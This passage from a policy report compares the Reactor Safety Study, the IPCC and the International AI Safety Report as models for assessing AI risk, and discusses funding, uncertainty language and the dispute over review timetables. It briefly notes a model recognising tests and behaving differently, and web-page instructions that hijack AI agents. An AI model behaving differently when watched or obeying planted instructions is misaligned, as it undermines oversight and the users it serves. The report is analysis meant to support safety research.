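Rasmussen's team had met the same difficulty. It gave no probability for sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attack a plant. Nuclear analysts could still learn a great deal about accidents while omitting deliberate attacks, but an analyst of AI misuse cannot omit them because they are the whole subject.

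Reactors are also easier to analyse because nearly every serious accident has to involve the fuel melting. By looking for whatever might melt the fuel, the team could be fairly confident of covering the main dangers. They could then rule out most of the roughly 130,000 conceivable accident sequences at Surry on physical grounds. If there is no electricity, for instance, none of the electric pumps will work, so the team didn't need to consider each pump separately. AI harms such as fake videos, stolen passwords and loss of human control don't all result from a single event, so an analyst can be much less sure of having listed every route to harm.

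Failure data are a further problem. In 1974 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, studied the reliability of weapons and spacecraft and concluded that confidence in a prediction depends on how much people have already used or tested the same or similar systems. Rasmussen's team answered that reactors consisted of familiar parts. AI developers can't say the same of a new model, which may have abilities that no earlier model had. They can easily test it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a melting reactor, but the results may mislead them because a model, unlike a pump, may recognise that it is being tested, as Claude 4.6 did, and behave differently.

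The lesson about independent failures applies to AI with little change. Suppose a company protects a model with trained refusals, an automatic filter and a monitor that reviews conversations afterwards, and each misses one harmful request in 100. If the failures are independent, one harmful request in a million gets past all three, but if the same disguised wording fools all of them, one in 100 does. Testers can check which case is closer to the truth by taking requests that get past one safeguard and trying them on the other two, without knowing how many attackers there are. If the overlap is large, the company should replace one of the safeguards with a different kind before it adds a fourth.

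## How the IPCC organises the study of climate change

Rasmussen's team wrote a single study of reactor accidents, and the American regulator seldom acted on it until a reactor melted down. For climate change, governments have instead had a standing organisation since 1988, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports to them every five to nine years. Government delegates approve each summary line by line, so a government can't easily dismiss a finding later.

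The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC, which has 195 member countries. It gathers experts to assess and summarise existing research for governments, and does no new research itself. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, describes IPCC reports in *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) as intended to be "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive". Authors may estimate how much a carbon tax would reduce emissions, for example, but may not recommend one.

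### One assessment from start to finish

Governments first decide what an assessment will cover. For the sixth assessment, experts met in Addis Ababa in May 2017 to draft an outline of each report, and governments approved the outlines that September. An outline lists the chapters and their topics, so a delegation that wants a subject covered has to argue for it at this stage, years before the chapters are written.

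Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. They nominated 2,858 people for the sixth assessment. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect to run each cycle, chose 721 of them in early 2018.

The IPCC divides its work among three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, such as how much the planet has warmed and why. Working Group II covers the effects on people and nature and how to adapt. Working Group III covers mitigation, which in climate policy means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. In this report's terms, all three groups do analysis, since even Working Group III studies mitigation rather than carrying it out.

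Each group's draft goes through three rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last. Authors have to answer every comment in writing, and review editors check that they have dealt with the serious ones. The table shows how much work this involved in the sixth assessment.

| Working group | Authors and review editors | Works cited | Review comments | Published |
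|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: physical science | 234 | over 14,000 | 78,007 | August 2021 |
| II: impacts and adaptation | 270 | over 34,000 | 62,418 | February 2022 |
| III: mitigation | 278 | over 18,000 | 59,212 | April 2022 |

That is almost 200,000 comments, or about 255 for each author and editor.

In the last step, governments approve the summary for policymakers, the short version that ministers and journalists read. Their delegates meet with the authors and go through it sentence by sentence on a screen. Any country can object or suggest other words. Authors can refuse a change that would misstate the science, and the meeting moves on only when nobody still objects. Working Group I's meeting lasted two weeks in the summer of 2021. Governments accept the report's long chapters as a whole, without negotiating the text.

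Once all three reports were out, a smaller team combined them into a synthesis report, which governments approved in March 2023, completing a cycle that began in 2015. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, puts the full assessment at about 8,000 pages. An earlier version, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), puts the synthesis report's summary at 34 pages.

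An organisation like the IPCC depends on other people's research. The IPCC's sixth assessment cites over 66,000 works, though some appear in more than one report. By comparison, the survey of machine-learning conferences found 2,328 AI safety papers. An assessment body for AI could organise that literature and point out gaps, but others would have to be paid to fill them.

### What an assessment costs

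The IPCC's own budget is small. Countries approved about 10 million Swiss francs ($11.7 million) for 2027, according to *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, a report by the news agency AFP in La Nación. The money pays for a small secretariat in Geneva, meetings, and travel by delegates and scientists from poorer countries. One in-person briefing before a session costs about 530,000 francs, or 5% of the year's budget. Host governments pay separately for most of the staff who support the working groups.

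The authors volunteer. Their universities and institutes keep paying their salaries, and nobody keeps a full record of the hours. If each of the 782 people in the table gave a fifth of their working time for three years, they would have contributed about 470 person-years, almost seven times what the Reactor Safety Study took. At $100,000 per person-year, that is $47 million of labour that doesn't appear in the IPCC's accounts, and the estimate leaves out thousands of reviewers.

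Research costs far more than assessment, and mitigation costs far more than research. The table compares a few yearly figures.

| Spending | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| IPCC budget, 2027 | $11.7 million |
| US federal programme for research on global change, mid-2010s | $2.5 billion |
| Investment in clean energy worldwide, 2025 (International Energy Agency) | $2.2 trillion |

For every dollar in the IPCC's budget, the American programme spent over $200 on research, and investors put about $190,000 into clean energy. The research figure covers only one country, and the investment figure overstates what the world spends for the sake of the climate, because it includes power grids and solar panels that people would have bought anyway for electricity. But even if the world spent ten times as much on climate research as the American programme did, research spending would be only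 about 1% of clean energy investment.

Under the broad definition, 27% of the people counted as working on AI risk were doing analysis. The climate figures are not good evidence that this share is far too high, because most climate mitigation consists of building expensive things such as wind farms, whereas a team can write a filter for a chatbot with a few salaries and some computing time. The order of events may also matter more than the shares. Scientists began measuring carbon dioxide in the air continuously in 1958, and when governments founded the IPCC 30 years later, hardly anyone was spending much to cut emissions for the sake of the climate. Analysis was most of the effort at first and became a small fraction only because mitigation grew so large.

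### A well-studied problem with a neglected part

Even a field with this much research can study the wrong things. In *The misallocation of climate research funding*, Overland and Sovacool (2020) examined a database of 4.3 million research grants from 333 funders, worth $1.3 trillion. They found that between 1990 and 2018 the natural and technical sciences received 770% more money for climate research than the social sciences. Only 0.12% of all research funding in the database went to the social science of mitigation, which covers questions such as why voters oppose a carbon tax or what persuades a household to replace its gas boiler.

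The 0.12% is a share of all research, including medicine and physics, so it would look small even if funders treated climate research sensibly. Comparing spending on the natural science and social science of climate change is more informative. Some of that gap is reasonable because natural science costs more to do; a satellite, for example, costs much more than a survey of voters. But Overland and Sovacool's argument doesn't depend on equal spending. By 2018 researchers had known for years that emissions were warming the planet and had known of many ways to cut them. The harder questions were about politics, habits and incentives, and funders spent the least on those.

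This complicates the claim that AI risk needs more analysis. A funder who doubled spending on analysis could put all of it into testing models, because people already know how to do that, and still learn little about which rules companies would obey. She needs to ask which missing answer would change a decision. For climate change, a better estimate of warming would probably have changed fewer decisions than a better understanding of why governments weren't acting on the estimates they had.

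### Fixed words for uncertainty

IPCC authors use calibrated uncertainty language, a fixed set of terms that have the same meaning throughout every report, so they don't use words such as "likely" and "probably" interchangeably.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | over 50% |
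| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, describes how well supported a finding is, based on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. Authors can use this scale even when they can't calculate a probability. It also distinguishes a 50% estimate based on careful studies from one given by a forecaster who has no idea.

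In the sixth assessment, for example, Working Group I's summary uses the term "likely" for its range of human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, which is 0.8°C to 1.3°C, with a best estimate of 1.07°C. These figures are based on three studies that used different statistical methods to separate human influence from natural causes such as volcanoes.

| Study | Best estimate | 5–95% range |
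|---|---|---|
| Haustein and colleagues (2017) | 1.06°C | 0.94–1.22°C |
| Gillett and colleagues (2021) | 1.11°C | 0.92–1.30°C |
| Ribes and colleagues (2021) | 1.03°C | 0.89–1.17°C |

The IPCC averaged the three studies' best estimates to get 1.07°C. Its range of 0.8 to 1.3°C is the narrowest, in whole tenths of a degree, that contains all three studies' ranges, whose lowest figure was 0.89°C and highest was 1.30°C.

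Each study gave a 90% probability range. The IPCC chose a range wide enough to cover all of their ranges, but called it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. The lower figure allows for errors that the three methods share, since the studies' errors, like the failures of Rasmussen's safety systems, may not be independent.

Readers can also follow a finding from one report to the next. The IPCC's 1995 report said only that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. The 2001 report judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. Human influence became "very likely" the main cause in the 2007 report and "extremely likely" in the 2013 report. The 2021 report gave no probability and called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI doubled within about a year, but the two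 numbers don't show how much the evidence had improved.

Experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues in two dozen countries found that members of the public read the IPCC's likelihood terms as probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Many take "very likely" to mean well under 90%. Printing the numbers next to the words helps. Calling the terms "calibrated" also overstates what has been shown. It means that they stand for fixed probabilities, and nobody can yet check whether nine in ten "very likely" statements about the year 2100 will come true.

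A "likely" range also leaves out up to a third of the probability, which may include the outcomes that matter most. The sixth assessment gives likely ranges for sea level rise by 2100 that reach about one metre under very high emissions. It adds, with low confidence, that nearly two metres cannot be ruled out, because nobody understands well enough how ice sheets break up. A city planning a flood barrier may care more about the two-metre figure than about the likely range. Anyone who adopted these terms for AI would face a worse version of this problem, because the outcomes people fear most have the least evidence.

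### Mistakes, caution and bargaining

The IPCC's most famous mistake appeared in Working Group II's 2007 report. A chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers that large could not melt so fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine interview. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the authors didn't fix it. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, after newspapers reported the error.

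The claim was one paragraph in a report of nearly a thousand pages and never reached the summary for policymakers. But it showed that an assessment can receive about 90,000 comments and still contain an error if authors can ignore the comment that identifies it. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to examine the whole process. In 2010 the council concluded that the process had worked well overall but that management had not kept up with its growth. It also criticised Working Group II for giving "high confidence" to statements too vague to disprove.

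The IPCC adopted much of the advice. It created an executive committee, a procedure for correcting errors, a policy on conflicts of interest and stricter guidance on the uncertainty terms. A committee still reviews the officers' declared interests, and it found no conflicts when it last met, in February 2026. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study had made similar complaints about overstated confidence in 1978, but the IPCC, unlike that study, was going to write another report and could apply the criticism to it.

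Some scientists argue that the IPCC usually errs by being too cautious in its projections. Its 2007 report projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea level rise by the 2090s, but excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the authors couldn't model it. They stated this, yet many readers remembered only the numbers. Later reports, with better models, gave higher ranges. People who need to agree on every sentence tend to leave out what they can't defend, which can make a catastrophic risk look smaller than they believe it is.

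Bargaining between governments is a more obvious worry. At the approval meeting for the 2014 mitigation report, delegates removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary. Several governments feared that others would use those groupings against them in negotiations for a new climate treaty. Some authors protested publicly. Others answered that governments had cut the figures without falsifying them, and that the same material stayed in the full report, where anyone could read it. This is a decent defence for researchers but a weaker one for a minister who reads only 34 of the 8,000 pages.

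Governments now object well before approval. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, Saudi Arabia, supported by India, wanted to delete an annex from a progress report because it described a workshop on tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly). Saudi Arabia argued that the panel had not approved the workshop and that the concept was scientifically flawed. A co-chair of Working Group I replied that authors should cover a topic when there is "a mountain of evidence" for it. The annex stayed, but the panel moved on without taking note of the progress report, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

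The IPCC's process is also slow. Working Group I stopped accepting new papers at the end of January 2021, and the synthesis report that drew on its work appeared in March 2023, when some of the evidence was more than two years old. The IPCC partly makes up for this with special reports on narrower subjects, including three in the sixth cycle, and a separate group of climate scientists has published yearly updates of the main indicators since 2023. A two-year delay does limited harm for climate change, which develops over decades. AI changes faster. In December 2024, Metaculus's professional forecasters were still well ahead of its bots, so an AI assessment published on the IPCC's schedule in December 2026 would be badly out of date when it came out.

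### Who takes part

Poorer countries have less say in the IPCC than their membership suggests. They had fewer authors for decades, but developing countries and those moving from planned to market economies supplied 44% of the people chosen for the sixth assessment and 51% for the seventh. Their governments still struggle to review thousands of pages of English, and many send only one or two delegates to meetings where rich countries have whole teams. Delegates from 106 of the 195 members attended the Bangkok session. Some poorer countries had stayed away because the main dispute wasn't on the provisional agenda.

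Online meetings are cheaper, but they can still keep countries from taking part. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December 2026 session reports that more than 30 African countries wrote beforehand to warn of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and that a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to take part. An AI assessment body that met online to save money would presumably lose many of the same countries.

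The panel works by consensus, which protects small delegations but also gives every country something close to a veto. India's delegate said in Bangkok that this is why it doesn't matter how many countries speak for or against a position. Governments could not approve the minutes of the three previous sessions, because some wanted the minutes to record which country had said what and others refused. Late in the week, Canada complained that the panel had heard "basically nothing" about the IPCC's scientific work.

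### Whether the reports changed what governments did

The reports have often come out shortly before major agreements. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, two years after the first assessment, and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, two years after the second. The IPCC finished the fifth in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement. These dates are weak evidence that the reports led to the agreements, since governments partly time the assessments to feed into negotiations.

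Britain's net-zero law is a better documented case. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming. It found that staying near that limit would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero, where removals balance remaining emissions, around 2050. A week later, British ministers asked their official advisers whether to tighten the national target. The advisers drew on the report in recommending net zero by 2050, and Parliament changed the law in June 2019. Credit for the change is hard to assign, because ministers had said in April 2018 that they would ask for this advice once the report was out. They already had some wish to go further, and the IPCC gave them a date and a number for the target.

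Emissions are a harsher test of the IPCC's influence. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose by more than 60%, from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990, when the first assessment appeared, to over 37 billion in 2024. They might have risen even faster without the IPCC, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Solar power, one of the main reasons for hope, became cheap after countries such as Germany subsidised it and Chinese factories made panels on a huge scale. Concern about the climate was one of several motives for the subsidies, and it is hard to say how much of that concern came from IPCC reports.

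The reports' importance in negotiations is easier to show. Buck and colleagues note that delegates at UN climate talks seldom question what the IPCC has approved, because their own governments helped approve it. Delegates can therefore discuss who should cut emissions without first proving again that emissions cause warming. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*, the head of the UN climate convention told the Bangkok session that 194 nations had stressed the importance of the IPCC's work at the previous year's climate summit. Such statements are easy to make, and better evidence is how hard governments have fought since 2024 over when the next reports will appear. They would have little reason to do so if they thought nobody would use the reports.

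A funder of AI research might conclude that an assessment can settle what is known and supply figures for a law that politicians are already considering, but that it doesn't give them a reason to accept the cost. For climate change, the cost has been the larger obstacle for at least 20 years.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake. The second ends at a climate summit in late 2028, and many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment finished by then. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted tying the schedule to that date and have argued that authors and reviewers need more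 time. Governments failed to agree on the schedule at six sessions in a row, the last in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

The Addis Ababa session reduced the proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
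| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

All four options put the physical science report in April or May 2028. Countries disagree about when to publish the other two, which cover the harm warming does and ways to cut emissions. The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even under the fastest option those two reports would arrive too late for it, though in time for the summit. Countries that sell a lot of oil have an obvious interest in keeping a new report on cutting emissions out of that summit. But the countries seeking delay also include Kenya, which sells almost no oil and has asked that authors get time to deal with comments and that reviews not run back to back.

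The complaint about haste has some merit. The IPCC chose the seventh assessment's authors in August 2025, so option 1 gives the mitigation group 37 months, compared with the 48 it took last time. But the plan for the sixth assessment, before the pandemic delayed it, allowed the group about 39 months, and few governments objected then. Hungary's delegate also fairly pointed out in Bangkok that extending a deadline doesn't by itself help anyone take part.

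The delegates' dispute nearly stopped the work. Some countries refused to approve a budget that implied a timetable they opposed, and without a budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend the money it has. In November, Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* that scientists working on the reports had warned about both problems in an open letter. On 4 December 2026, at the end of a three-day online session, governments agreed on money for 2027 and postponed the timetable decision again, to a meeting in Singapore in March.

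Accounts of that agreement differ. The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports, but a co-chair of Working Group I called the announcement "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). A French diplomatic source told AFP that the countries opposed to the 2028 date had wanted only a partial budget and had backed down, partly because China changed its position. But three days later Carbon Brief reported that the budget was partial, and that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had called it a "severe compromise". Carbon Brief's account is probably more reliable because it is later and more detailed.

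The IPCC will be short of money whatever the timetable. Countries contribute voluntarily, and it spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025. In March 2026 its secretariat projected that the reserves would run out by the end of 2028. South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150%, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, long one of the largest donors, to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other international organisations. His administration had already kept federal scientists away from a session in early 2025. American researchers can still take part. A group of American universities nominated authors for the seventh assessment when the government did not, and an American, Kate Calvin, was still co-chairing the mitigation group in March 2026.

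The IPCC's dependence on governments is therefore both its main advantage and its main weakness. A private group such as Open Philanthropy could publish Carlsmith's report whenever it was ready, because no government delegation could delay it, but no delegation had agreed to the report.

### Whether AI should write the assessments

An IPCC assessment looks like a job that AI could do much faster. Authors search tens of thousands of papers, decide which are sound and summarise them. Buck and colleagues cite work in which AI agents take hours to complete systematic reviews that used to take months. The IPCC has no general policy on using AI yet. At least two of its working groups have hired an AI officer, and staff are preparing guidance for people writing a special report on cities.

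Governments disagree about how far the IPCC should go in using AI. At the session in Bangkok, Iraq supported its use because it could save a lot of time. Russia wanted to stop authors from treating it as an authoritative source. Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil asked for guidelines. Any general policy needs consensus, and governments there couldn't agree on whether to set up a group to review the IPCC's rules. Authors will therefore probably have to make many of these decisions for themselves.

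Buck and colleagues think the benefits are real but worry that AI could weaken the agreement the process produces. Hundreds of researchers debate until they reach a shared view, and then governments accept a summary of it. If AI did the reading and writing, the text might be just as accurate while far fewer people had been persuaded of it. Buck and colleagues also expect "shadow versions", in which a group with a political aim has AI assess the same papers and presents the result as more complete than the official one. Governments might respond by defending the approved text even more firmly, since it would be the only version they had signed.

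Chatbots raise a smaller version of the same problem. Two officials who ask one about melting permafrost may get slightly different answers, and both may omit the IPCC's carefully chosen uncertainty terms. An official IPCC chatbot that drew its answers from the reports would reduce this risk. But it could still misinterpret a passage, and settings that make its answers repeatable would then make it repeat the error.

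AI may help most with participation. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which people who aren't native English speakers needed 91% more time to read a scientific paper and 51% more to write one. A delegation of two could use AI to translate a draft, find the passages about its own region and prepare comments. Other countries have a whole ministry to do this work. Lack of time for review is one of the main reasons governments give for wanting the reports in 2029. If AI removed that obstacle, it would be clearer which governments had other reasons.

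Faster drafting would help the timetable less. Delegates have failed for almost three years to agree on dates, and approving every line of the summary in person would take them as long as it does now, even if an AI system wrote all 8,000 pages overnight.

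## The International AI Safety Report

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two weeks earlier, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, proposed that governments set up a panel of scientists modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* that lawmakers were about to regulate a technology they didn't understand. The panel would report regularly on which AI models existed, what they could do, who was using them and where they might be in three years. It would do no research of its own and propose no policies, which Suleyman and Schmidt expected to keep it impartial.

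Eight days later the two published a fuller plan with five co-authors, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, limited the panel to safety and security and gave it no power to regulate. It would protect trade secrets so that companies would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. They left open how to secure long-term funding, persuade many countries to join and keep politics out.

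Both texts describe a body like the IPCC but without the governments. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats", but climate negotiators accept the IPCC's summaries in large part because diplomats are involved. Three of the fuller plan's seven authors ran or had run technology companies. A panel limited to finding facts would have suited those companies, though that doesn't make it a bad idea.

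In *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours less regulation, rejected the IPCC as a model for AI. It repeated complaints that the IPCC is too pessimistic, that its scientists feel pressure to conform and that governments stack author teams with ideological allies. It also feared that a panel on AI might come to approve AI models before companies could sell them. The charge of pessimism is doubtful, since some climate scientists think the IPCC is too optimistic. The worry about conformity is harder to dismiss for AI, because so few people study its risks full time and many of them know each other.

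In a later proposal, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the Stanford researcher Bommasani (2025) distinguished between producing evidence, summarising it and getting scientists to agree on what it means. He considered the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, the best summary available. But he thought nobody was organising agreement, and he wanted NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to do it. Researchers respect the conference, and over 16,000 people attended in 2024, but he acknowledged that it depends on AI companies for much of its funding.

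Lack of expertise may be a bigger problem. Machine-learning researchers can judge whether a safeguard resists attack, but most have no special knowledge of how hard it is to grow a dangerous virus or how employers will respond to cheaper software. Governments would also have no more reason to accept the conference's conclusions than those of any other group of experts.

### How the report is made

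The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to a release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The first edition was published in January 2025. The second followed on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

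Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for the text. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). For the 2026 edition he worked with two lead writers, three chapter leads and 28 other writers. One chapter lead is Malcolm Murray, whose team modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks. The writers also include Bommasani and two researchers from Forethought, the small macrostrategy organisation.

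Governments take part through an advisory panel. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member. China is among these countries, but the United States, which produced nearly two-thirds of 2024's notable AI models, is not. Panel members comment on the draft but cannot block it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

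Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel and 24 senior advisers, as well as about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The senior advisers disagree a good deal. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while Arvind Narayanan argues that it will spread slowly, like earlier technologies. Choosing advisers with such different views is a reasonable answer to CEI's worry about groupthink, but Bengio and the writers decide which of the advisers' comments to accept.

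| | IPCC sixth assessment | AI safety report, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| People writing and editing | 782 | 33 and the chair |
| Works cited | over 66,000 | over 1,400 |
| Time from planning to publication | over seven years | one year |
| Age of the newest evidence at publication | six months to over two years | about two months |
| Response to reviewers | written answer to every comment | changes where the writers think appropriate |
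| Governments' power over the summary | approve every line | none |

If the 33 writers each worked for four months and the 14 secretariat staff for a full year, the 2026 edition took about 25 person-years, roughly a third of the labour in the Reactor Safety Study. The writers can work this fast because no delegation has to agree to the text, but this also lets a minister who dislikes a finding say that her government never approved it.

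The lighter review also removes a protection against errors, because the AI report's writers don't have to answer every comment as IPCC authors do. Even with that rule, a false claim about Himalayan glaciers got into an IPCC report. The AI report's writers may also cite work that no journal has reviewed, which is probably unavoidable in a field where companies publish much of the evidence themselves. Bommasani explains that they choose sources for their originality, influence, and openness about methods and limitations. They put an asterisk beside references that come mainly from AI companies, so readers can see which findings rely on them.

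Even a yearly edition turned out to be too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, announced the first of two shorter "Key Updates" published in late 2025. The second covered safeguards and companies' plans for managing risk. Events again moved quickly after the 2026 edition, which had reported that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Six months later, OpenAI was slowing its release of Astra over the model's possible hacking abilities.

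### One risk in detail

The International AI Safety Report's seven pages on biological and chemical weapons are an example of how it handles evidence. The question is whether AI makes it easier for someone to build such a weapon. No experiment can test that directly, so the report combines several weaker kinds of evidence.

Some of the evidence comes from tests of knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at working out what had gone wrong in virology experiments, but a person who gets good advice still has to carry out the experiment.

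Uplift studies address the question more directly, because they compare people who use an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but their samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and the models they tested were soon out of date. A later study by Anthropic found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic was testing its own product, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this ability.

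The International AI Safety Report also considers specialised AI tools for biology. In one survey, researchers judged that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools in another survey had any safeguards. In a laboratory demonstration, scientists used such a tool to design from scratch a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people.

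The International AI Safety Report also describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a model with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not exclude a serious danger. The safeguards show only that the tests weren't good enough to settle whether the models were dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues report that experts draw different conclusions from this. Some think novices will still fail because they need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Others think AI already makes the work somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Experts also disagree about whether the main danger is a novice who becomes capable or an expert who becomes faster. Bengio and colleagues judge that recent studies suggest AI helps substantially, but that larger studies are needed. They don't say how likely an attack is or how much AI has changed that likelihood.

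An IPCC author would normally describe a finding like this with a term from a fixed scale. The International AI Safety Report sometimes uses similar words, as when it calls AI "very likely" to have contributed to the recent rise in phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or money. Its reasons are that AI can clearly do the work and that several sources report criminals using it. But it gives no percentage, so a reader can't tell whether "very likely" means 80% or 99%.

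The reports are just as cautious about the risk that people lose control of AI. They trace disagreement about it to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy them. This is a clear way to divide the dispute, and it overlaps with Carlsmith's premises. Unlike Carlsmith, the reports give no probabilities, which is defensible given how far his reviewers disagreed. The 2026 edition includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios, but these concern how capable AI will become, not how much harm it will do.

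As a result, an official can learn a lot about each of eight risks without learning which is worst. Bengio and colleagues list setting priorities among the risks as a problem policymakers still have to solve. The funder with ten researchers would be better informed after reading the report, but she would have to rank the risks herself.

### What nobody has measured

Every chapter on a risk includes a passage on missing evidence. The most common complaint is that nobody knows how often a harm happens or how bad it is.

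AI-made sexual images are a good example because the harm is clearly real. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Beyond a few such surveys, most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents. These can miss many cases, since victims may be too ashamed or afraid to report what happened, and companies that lose money to a faked voice may prefer to keep quiet. Reports can also increase simply because journalists have become more interested. Bengio and colleagues therefore cannot say how common AI-assisted extortion is, or how much abusive material pupils make of each other.

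It is hard to establish whether AI has caused an increase in cyberattacks. Criminals and state-backed groups certainly use AI, and several kinds of attack have increased. But better detection could explain some of the increase, and the attackers might have carried out the same attacks without AI.

The International AI Safety Report finds that even less is known about whether mitigations work outside the laboratory. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI-made videos that people recognised from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Tools for detecting fake media do about 50% worse on real-world examples than on standard tests. Attacks that hide instructions in a web page to hijack an AI agent succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often.

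There is little outside evidence about companies' safety plans either. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025. The number of companies with a plan more than doubled that year, but nobody yet knows how well the plans work, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Bengio and colleagues found hardly any AI-specific evidence on measures that would help society cope with an attack or accident, such as stockpiling medicines or keeping offline backups.

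Uncertainty about the size of a risk compounds uncertainty about how well a measure would reduce it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI-assisted fraud costs a country between $100 million and $1 billion a year, and that a labelling rule would prevent between 1% and 20% of it. The rule is then worth between $1 million and $200 million a year. If a survey fixed the yearly cost at $500 million, the range would be $5 million to $100 million. If a trial instead established that the rule prevents 10% of the fraud, the range would be $10 million to $100 million. The trial narrows the range more, even though it doesn't measure the size of the danger.

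Trials of this kind count as analysis, but they are very different from the strategy research that Rozendal and colleagues wanted, and the people who build or operate the safeguards are often best placed to run them. Anyone who accepts the 2026 edition's account of the gaps could reasonably spend new analysis funding on testing existing protections before paying for another forecast of catastrophe.

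### Risks and mitigations by the page

The 2026 edition has 130 pages between the introduction and the conclusion, in three chapters.

| Chapter | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do now and may do by 2030 | 28 | 22% |
| Risks | 52 | 40% |
| Risk management | 50 | 38% |

The International AI Safety Report, like the IPCC's reports, consists entirely of analysis. Judging by its chapters, it gives risks and mitigations almost equal attention, but much of the risk management chapter is about understanding risks. Eight of that chapter's pages explain why AI is hard to study and govern. Another 15 cover risk management practices and include tables of 37 methods, of which 21 are for identifying or analysing risks, nine are for reducing them, and seven are for assigning responsibility and keeping records.

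Apart from a one-page introduction, the remaining pages cover technical safeguards, models that anyone can download and modify, and ways to help society withstand harm. These topics take up 26 pages, or 20% of the total. Mitigation therefore takes up between 20% and 38% of the text, plus a short passage in each of the eight sections on risks.

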